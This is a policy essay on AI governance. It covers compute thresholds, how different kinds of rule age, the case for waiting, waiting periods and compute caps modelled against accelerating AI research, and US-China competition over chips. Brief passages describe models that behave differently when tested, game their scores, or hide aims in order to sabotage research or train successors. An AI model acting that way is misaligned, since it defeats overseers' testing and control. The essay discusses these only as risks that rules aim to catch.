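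Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, argues that compute thresholds gave regulators what he calls legibility and efficiency. Legibility meant they could see who was buying chips and roughly predict what the next model would do. Efficiency meant they could put duties on a few rich companies and leave ordinary users alone. If progress comes from many sources, regulators may have to watch more companies and look more closely at how people use AI.

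Caputo would replace the threshold with several measures, starting with more transparency from developers. If there are too many developers to track, regulators could track their methods instead, since there will probably be fewer. Training on sensitive biological data could trigger extra checks. Cloud providers could report customers who use unusual amounts of run-time compute, though they would have to find out what those customers were doing, which is more intrusive than counting chips. Governments could also build automated tests and offer them free to small companies in return for a safety certificate. Caputo mostly rejects attempts to control ideas. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked.

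In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, US and British thresholds he reviewed put no duties on run-time use, so he rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and users who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Ansari still wants to keep training thresholds as a first filter.

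Caputo's starting point is also out of date. He wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and he presented the end of the pretraining era as likely but uncertain. In February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Better algorithms may explain much of that. Even so, a legislature that had abolished compute thresholds in 2025 because it believed pretraining was finished would have acted too soon. Caputo had himself warned against heavy-handed rules based on technical assumptions that can change.

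### How different kinds of rule age

Every rule assumes something about AI, so some change in AI could break it. But different kinds of rule make different assumptions.

| Kind of rule | Example | Change in AI that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | A threshold of 10²⁵ operations | The same capability comes from much less training compute |
| General standard | A duty to take reasonable care | Nobody can trace a harm to any person's or company's choices |
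| Duty on process | Risk assessments and incident reports | Models cause harm that nobody foresaw, or the first serious incident is a catastrophe |
| Company or revenue trigger | Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California's SB 53 | Small companies, or groups that sell nothing, reach the frontier |
| Conditional commitment | Stronger security once a model passes a test for dangerous skills | Models outgrow the tests, or behave differently when tested |
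| Delegated agency power | The Commission's power to change its compute threshold | New abilities appear faster than the agency can act, or outside its remit |
| Sunset clause | A rule that expires after three years unless renewed | A dangerous advance comes just after the rule lapses |
| Regulators' own use of AI | Automated testing of new models | Developers' private models become much stronger than the regulator's |

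General standards last longer than technical specifications because they don't name particular technologies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) favours them because detailed rules can't anticipate every case. But even a broad rule can contain a hidden assumption. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects original works of authorship in any medium "now known or later developed", which covered digital files without amendment. The word "authorship" caused the difficulty with AI, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that an author must be human.

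Rules that require a process, such as risk assessment, also survive most technical change, because a company can assess the risks of any kind of model. But people can only assess risks they can imagine. Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk by "reasonably foreseeable" effects, when some of the worst failures in complex systems are unforeseeable. Reporting can also become a routine that produces reports nobody reads. Dickinson and Frazier compare these reports with American environmental impact statements, which can cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, although the government has little information about their benefits.

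In a conditional commitment, lawmakers or companies agree in advance what they will do if a danger arises, so they don't have to predict when it will. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers of this kind for public bodies, such as automatically suspending a system when certain incidents occur. Tests for such dangers have to keep up with the models, however, and METR had already run short of sufficiently hard tasks by May 2026.

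Agencies can update rules faster than legislatures if they have the authority and the staff. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, doubts that American agencies have either. The Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. The federal AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

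Kornbluh wants Congress to set firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency had set no treatment standard for a waste by the final deadline, companies could no longer put that waste in landfills. Kornbluh also describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 2.8 times in those six months. Hazard levels for cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably still be usable by then, but a list of particular models might not.

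Sunset clauses make lawmakers reconsider a rule instead of leaving it in place by default. Dickinson and Frazier would add "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until an agency can enforce it, and mandatory reviews of whether the rule worked. They doubt American legislators will do this work. If Congress is deadlocked, a sunset clause would end useful rules along with obsolete ones.

Regulators could use AI to speed up their work. Kolt and colleagues think that there may be too many systems in use for people to oversee manually, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They also note that models with similar designs can share weaknesses, so a regulator's model might miss the faults it was meant to find.

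Soft law is the quickest way to respond to rapid AI progress because nobody has to pass a statute. Gary Marchant, who wrote about the pacing problem in 2011, recommends it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He and a colleague studied 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. The better ones had some indirect enforcement. In stem cell research, for example, leading journals publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. Marchant says that guidelines work best when companies also benefit from following them, so companies could stop following a guideline if an advance in AI made it much more profitable to ignore.

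### The case for waiting

Under all these designs, lawmakers act now and adjust later, but some scholars think they should usually wait. One argument for waiting comes from finance. A company that can build a factory now or later has what economists call a real option, which is worth money because the company can wait for more information. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this idea to regulators, who can also wait before using their authority.

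Rinehart gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Suppose a proposed rule has a probability p of being useful. If it is useful, adopting it now is worth B. If it is a mistake, it costs K, because statutes are hard to repeal. Waiting a year will show which it is, but a useful rule adopted a year late is worth less by an amount d. Then

value of acting now = pB − (1 − p)K

value of waiting = p(B − d)

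and waiting is better when (1 − p)K is greater than pd. If p is one half, B is 10, K is 8 and d is 2, acting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 4.

Dickinson and Frazier give reasons to think K is large. Businesses organise themselves around a statute, and the people who earn a living from compliance then defend it. One large state can also set the rules for everybody, as when California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that lawmakers can't gather the detailed knowledge they need about a fast-moving technology, and that large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour.

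These writers would rely on general law in the meantime. If a chatbot makes a false statement that ruins someone's reputation, a court can ask whether the company was at fault for publishing it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Product liability and negligence law can cover accidents in the same way. Courts decide actual cases, so they don't have to guess what AI will do in five years. Rinehart adds that more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI.

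This is a strong argument against premature rules, but it doesn't support the claim that rules are futile. If no rule could change anything, B and K would both be near zero and there would be little reason to wait. Dickinson worries about bad statutes because he thinks they can influence an industry for a long time. His alternative is also a form of governance, since a court that makes a developer pay damages is applying the law. He and Frazier also accept narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates new systemic risks.

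### What waiting can cost

Waiting is valuable only if the lawmaker can still act usefully afterwards. If the harm would happen during the year of waiting and could never be undone, then d equals B and waiting is worth nothing, while acting now is still worth 1 in the example above.

The case for waiting is also weaker when a rule is easy to repeal, which supports Collingridge's advice to favor decisions that can be reversed. If a sunset clause cut the loss caused by a mistake from 8 to 1, acting now would be worth 4.5 and waiting only 4, even with no irreversible harm.

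Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from delay can grow exponentially, while the burden of acting early grows only linearly. If a harm doubles every week, a four-week delay makes it 16 times as large, but four weeks of unnecessary precautions are only four times as burdensome as one. They compare this with a pandemic, in which a lockdown does the most good before anyone has complete information. Their argument applies to harms that spread quickly through connected systems, such as a failure in AI that controls a power grid, and less to harms that grow slowly. The evidence for it comes more from epidemics and network failures than from measured harms from AI.

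General law is weakest against catastrophic harm. Courts usually award damages after the event, and they need a defendant who can pay. That works for defamation or a car crash, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But outsiders can't detect much if developers keep the evidence to themselves. Requiring developers to report incidents and test results would help, and this requirement would be easier to repeal than most rules.

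According to Xavier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, which may entrench weak measures, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating what is uncertain, and reviewing the controls every three or six months.

Parson accepts that authorities will sometimes have to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need. He would let them tighten or loosen those controls as they learn, and would let technical experts make more of the decisions. He admits that this would move some power away from elected legislatures, so voters might have less say over the rules that are best able to keep up with AI.

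## How much time a rule can gain when AI speeds up AI research

The futility argument's third premise is that once AI speeds up AI research, too little time will remain for any rule to matter. This became easier to test in late 2026. In November, Dario Amodei proposed specific limits on how soon companies may use new models to build better ones, and around the same time forecasters estimated how much time these and other limits would gain. Their estimates range from two or three days for delaying one training run to about a year for capping the computing power used for research.

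### How AI could speed up AI research

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code, try it on a small model and decide whether the result justifies a full training run. AI models already write much of the code. As they get better at choosing and running experiments, a company gets more research done each month and finishes its next model sooner. That model speeds up research again, so each generation may take less time than the one before.

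*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026, quoted in Häggström) describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code or make their chips calculate more efficiently. At the other end, models would build their own successors without any human taking part or understanding how. Amodei says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind has attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

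Several bottlenecks could keep the generations from getting shorter. A talk for Anthropic's staff, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, mentions these: software improvements may get harder to find, companies have to retrain new models from scratch, and experiments may need a lot of computing power. It concludes that none of these is decisive.

In a simple model of the first bottleneck, each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI software more efficient by r doublings, and more efficient software does proportionally more research. If the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is greater than 1, and more time when r is less than 1. Nobody knows r with much confidence. Companies also keep buying chips, which can sustain fast progress even when r is low.

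### Why a delay to one model doesn't stop the process

If a company has to wait before using a new model for research, its researchers carry on with the old one. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as people working without AI, and the new model would make it s₂ times as fast. A wait of length w then delays the next generation by

delay = w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

because the old model gets through a fraction s₁/s₂ of the work that the new one would have done during the wait.

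For example, suppose each generation of models would take a year to develop without AI help, and three successive models make research 2, 3 and 4 times as fast. Without a wait, the next three generations take 6, 4 and 3 months. If the first model is already in use, but the company must wait two months before using each later one, they take 6, 4.7 and 3.5 months, because the company keeps working with the previous model during each wait. The two waits total four months but delay the last generation by only about five weeks.

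Under the formula, a wait also gains more time when the new model speeds up research more. If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, a two-month wait would gain 1.8 months. If new models began to arrive at intervals shorter than the wait, researchers would be stuck with a model several generations old, and the formula would understate the delay. In a passage quoted by Gould and Bostock, Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from accelerating out of control. The comparison is a good one because a wait slows research most when research is accelerating fastest.

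### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

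The same law would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, and an agency could extend it substantially.

Anthropic has set its own limits without waiting for Congress, but they are weaker. Its waiting period lasts 14 days and rules out only research aimed at making future models more capable. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei may lengthen either delay, and he says no safety incident prompted the move. The newspaper links the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race.

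If a waiting-period law compared each model only with the one just before it, a company could make many small improvements without ever triggering a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers it learned in training). Until the wait ended, the developer could only test the model for safety or continue training it. The proposal allows training to continue because a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime and speed up the next training run.

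In December 2026 California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that would turn such ideas into law. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes and supports it. From April 2027 the bill would impose a waiting period and limit the share of compute that goes to frontier research. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

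### How the takeoff model works

Most of the estimates come from one computer model. The AI Futures Project built it to simulate "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from helping with AI research to far exceeding human ability. In the simulation, people and AI agents use computing power to run experiments that improve the algorithms. Better algorithms and more chips then produce a more capable AI, which does more of the research. The forecasters estimate a rule's effect by comparing when AI reaches a milestone with and without the rule.

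One important input is taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) describes the group's assumption that AI's taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If researchers' taste follows a bell curve, that is the distance from the median researcher to the best of about 740. Another input, computing power, grows along a fixed path in both the group's model and ronbodkin's variant. In ronbodkin's estimate, it grows by about 180% a year, multiplying by about 2.8 each year.

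ronbodkin's variant splits taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large model. AI can practise this, because the large run shows whether the judgement was right. The other is judging whether a better score reflects something people actually value. That is hard to practise, since models can game the scores and the real test comes only in use. If AI improves as fast at both, the variant puts the automation of nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If its judgement of real value improves by only 0.5 standard deviations a year, the date moves to February 2029. One contestable assumption thus shifts the forecast by 20 months.

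### The estimated delays

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate delays to superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) assessed limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
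| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
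| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A wait delays later milestones more because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about 14 days and superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström's earlier, rougher estimate was 6 × 14 = 84 days. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control and that progress would stop completely during each wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that, mainly because research continues during the wait.

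The pretraining delay gains so little time because it happens only once and other research continues during it. When training starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a six-week delay may make Anthropic fall behind its competitors but hardly change when the industry develops dangerous AI.

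### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland calls the assumptions about the 60- to 90-day wait generous. The wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. The results are also medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's figures fit well with Lifland's, but they only weakly confirm his because both come from the same model.

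The dates are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter, and moved them earlier within three months of publishing the model. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects predictions from November 2026. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

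The forecasters could be wrong about the dates and still be right about the delay, because they use the same inputs with and without the rule. If takeoff begins a year later than they expect, a 60-day wait might still gain about four months. But the delay does depend on how fast takeoff is. If each new model made research only 5% faster, a 60-day wait would gain about three days per generation, according to the formula above. A waiting period therefore gains the least time when AI research accelerates slowly, though that is also when people have the least need for it.

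### Limiting compute instead

Larsen and Dean get a much longer delay because their rule immediately cuts compute, one of the main inputs to research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would cut research to less than a quarter of its former share, and most of the rest would go to customers and safety work.

A rough calculation shows why this might gain about a year. If a company's total compute grows by a factor of 2.8 each year, 15% of the new total will equal 64% of the old one after about 17 months. This would put the company's experiments about 17 months behind. The delay to capabilities should be somewhat shorter, because researchers and their AI models would try to get more out of each experiment.

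In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the group's researchers, elifland and romeo (2026), consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more long-term benefits, so they would ideally have both. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested stronger versions of each. Its waiting period would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its cap would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else.

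A cap is hard to enforce because somebody has to decide what counts as research on capabilities. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job their chips run, classify it, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. They would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) says that the basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

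A waiting period needs similar accounts. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Nobody has yet tried either rule on a company with a strong reason to cheat, so the estimates in the table show what full compliance would achieve.

### What the time is worth

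A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses it well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to restrain capabilities. The delays in the table measure only the last of these.

Developers could use the time to test new models before relying on them. annawang would start with a wait of 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or a task runs for a long time. Developers could also improve security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Constantin reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

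Governments could use the time too. Four months is ample for an agency that already has the power to act. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, ruled on AI voices in 18 days. But four months is too short for most legislatures. California took nearly a year to pass SB 53 and bring it into force, about as much time as the 15% cap would gain.

Some of the benefit of a waiting period doesn't depend on how long it delays superintelligence. A model with hidden aims could sabotage research or train its successor to share those aims. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues favour keeping new models out of AI research partly because this delays when a model could do so. A few weeks might be enough for testers to catch such a model, but only if their tests can detect hidden aims.

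A rule that gains no time, and so scores zero in the table, can still greatly reduce risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. If the company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. This was within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research. The result depends on more compute for safety research reliably making AI safer, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

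The timing of a delay may also matter. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist, many of whom advanced AI might save from disease. Under many of its assumptions, the best plan is to develop general AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. It also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. On this view, a short pause just before the most dangerous step could be worth more than a long one years earlier.

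### Whether it is enough

Amodei, Lifland and Häggström disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He opposes stopping, because he sees great benefits in AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He thinks careful companies need to slow down somewhat during the most dangerous period. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's models, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

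Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that AI companies are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even if AI helps with the research. Because China is not that many years behind, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause American research now to gain time for negotiations. He still welcomes the waiting period as a useful first step, and calls even the 14-day version "non-negligible". Larsen and Dean also say that the year gained by their cap would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that it should be used to set up something more durable.

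Häggström's objection is partly moral. He compares frontier developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay on pacing sounded to him like a proposal to slow to 50, but the 14-day wait made him revise that to 85. He writes that he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but that Anthropic could also stop. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. This moral argument doesn't depend on the takeoff model or the estimated length of the delay.

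How much a delay reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If every extra year of safety work halved the risk, the 126 days gained by a 60-day wait would reduce it by about a fifth, but by only about 2% if halving the risk took ten years of work. The takeoff model can't show which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

### Too little or nothing

These estimates count against the claim that governance changes nothing. The forecasters expect AI research to accelerate dramatically, yet they still find that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year and a compute cap close to a full year. The objection that these measures change too little is largely sound, at least by Amodei's standard of an extra year or two. People who accept it have a reason to want a longer wait or a stricter cap, but they would need a separate argument to conclude that no rule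 can help.

A delay might not change the outcome. Companies might do nothing useful with the extra time, or safety might require a breakthrough that is decades away. A rule could also come too late. The AI Futures Project's median date for the automation of nearly all white-collar work is July 2027, according to ronbodkin. If that is right, SB 27 would take effect about three months earlier, and a federal law that took two years to pass would miss the period it was meant to slow down. Governments with the power to block training could act sooner, and companies can start waiting immediately. But a company that waits alone slows only its own research, and the industry may hardly slow down if a rival is just a few weeks behind.

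## Whether competition defeats any rule

A company or country that holds back alone may lose its lead to a rival. The futility argument's fourth premise is that competition always defeats whoever accepts restraint, so restraint only changes who leads in AI. Whether that is true depends on what each side would gain by racing while the other holds back, and on what it expects the other to do.

### When restraint pays

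Suppose two rival companies or countries each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The table shows how one of them rates each outcome under two sets of assumptions. Game theorists call the first an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

| One rival's choice | The other's choice | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 4 |
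| Race | Restrain | 3 | 5 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 |

Only the reward for racing alone differs. In the assurance game both rivals like mutual restraint best, perhaps because they think hurried AI is dangerous whoever builds it. If p is the chance that the other side restrains, then

value of restraining = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

and restraint pays when p is greater than 2/3.

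Each side's expectations about the other therefore decide the result. If each thinks the other is as likely to race as not, racing is worth 2.5 on average and restraining only 2. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining. Each then sees the other race and concludes it was right to expect the worst. Someone who persuades a government that its rival will never hold back can help start a race that neither government wanted.

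In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint whatever p is. Each side races even if it is certain that the other will restrain, so pessimists are right about this game, and reassurance won't change the result. Rivals who are racing look the same in both games, so their racing doesn't show that they would refuse a deal.

A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. If inspectors reliably catch a lone racer, and being caught costs it 2, racing alone pays 3 instead of 5. If they catch it only with probability q, restraint pays when

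p > 2 / (1 + 2q)

With q at 75%, each side needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will restrain itself. With q at 50% or less, no level of trust is enough. A heavier penalty of 4, reliably applied, lowers the required trust to 40%. But restraining while the other side races still yields 0, so it is unwise however heavy the penalty on lone racers. A treaty needs a way to catch cheats, and each side must also believe that the other is really joining.

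People disagree about which game describes AI because they disagree about what the winner would gain. Goujon and Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, say the fundamental question is whether AI that builds its own successors would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. A decisive lead would make it very rewarding to race while others hold back. But if the winner would probably lose control of its AI, racing while others hold back is worth little, and a government that came to believe this would have less reason to race.

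### What two-player games leave out

Restraint is harder because there are more than two frontier developers. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is below the two-thirds that the assurance game requires. A national law helps because it binds every company in the country at once. Companies can't easily coordinate like this themselves. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

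Rivals also choose more than once. They can slow down for three months, check on each other, and then decide whether to continue, so a side that trusts wrongly loses three months rather than the whole contest. This makes restraint less risky than it looks in the table, unless three months is long enough for a cheater to gain a permanent lead.

Companies may compete over safety as well as speed. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is mostly his own account. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and that this encourages others to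 join both races.

A law can change what companies compete for. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that new technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and that regulation rewards some uses and punishes others. If a company could sell a model only after outside testers had passed it, being first to pass would be worth a lot.

### How much of its lead the United States could spend

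People who argue that competition defeats any rule usually cite China, saying that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. How much American companies could slow down before that happened depends on how far ahead they are.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the leading US models "at least several months ahead" in May. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) matched the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

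Other reports describe a small and shrinking gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the performance gap at 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. These figures don't necessarily contradict the estimates in months. When the best models score close to the maximum on a test, even a model from half a year ago may be only a few points behind.

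Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and American restraint doesn't slow China at all. A 60-day waiting period, with its estimated delay of 126 days, would leave the United States almost three months ahead. A 15% cap on research compute, with its delay of about a year, would put China five months ahead. On these assumptions, the premise holds for the cap but not for the waiting period.

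Lifland wants an immediate pause in American AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would give up progress by pausing, so a pause is better evidence of its intentions than a speech, and in the assurance game it could raise China's estimate of p. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while the government tried to slow China down.

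### Chips and the size of the lead

The United States leads China by more in computing power than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

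Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030, under loose and strict American controls.

| US controls | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: Chinese firms may rent US computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: tight limits on sales, smuggling and rental | 17 times | 5 times |

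Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others argue that strict controls would speed up China's chip industry. If they are right, strict controls might move China from slow growth to quick growth, and the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 with or without them. The controls would still matter before then, since Rhodium Group expects them to double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12 times. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that there is little evidence its efforts will threaten the American lead.

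Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and less copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough to cover even the one-year delay from a compute cap. For this reason, some people who want American companies to slow down also want to deny China chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

The penalty that turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game falls only on a side that races while the other restrains. Export controls, however, aren't that kind of penalty, because the United States withholds its best chips from China whatever China does. Washington could change this by offering chips in return for limits that inspectors could check. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, which leaves little room for such a trade. Anthropic expects talks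 to go best when the United States is far ahead, but a country far behind may see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep it behind.

### How far China follows American models

If Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models, American restraint slows them too. Lifland and colleagues argue that US companies would then have weaker models for Chinese companies to distil, and worse algorithms for them to steal. Suppose a share c of China's progress depends on American work. An American delay of D months then costs the United States only about

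(1 − c) × D

months of its lead. If c is one half, a one-year delay costs six months, which a seven-month lead could just cover.

There is no agreed figure for c. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close by using their own talent, gaps in the export controls and large-scale distillation. In July it urged tighter controls, arguing that unauthorised distillation was closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. But the Chinese company Zhipu AI reached first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models write software largely on their own. It couldn't have done that just by imitating the models it beat. Bloomberg Intelligence credits Chinese firms with more efficient methods, which would still work if American progress slowed.

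Open-weight models make restraint harder to sustain. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they repaired. If open-weight models follow six or seven months behind closed ones, a rule that keeps an American company from releasing a model with a dangerous skill delays public access to that skill by about half a year. A rule that slows frontier development may cause a longer delay, because developers of open-weight models would have less to copy. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, which would also lengthen the delay.

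### Whether anyone can check

Checking domestic companies is the easier part. In his September essay, Amodei said he wants independent evaluators inside each company and called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

Some rules need little judgement from inspectors. Lifland and colleagues suggest a temporary pause in which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, so that any large training run would be a violation. They also suggest requiring companies to publish their safety research, so that auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety. They think the US government could require some form of pacing now, with almost no preparation.

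Checking another country is much harder, as the trade in smuggled chips shows. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips, which Peter Barnett estimates is enough to train a frontier model. In December, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many of the company's chips had reached Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of supplying Chinese customers. He could not or would not say, McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* If the American government can't find out where American chips went, it would struggle to count the chips in a secret Chinese data centre.

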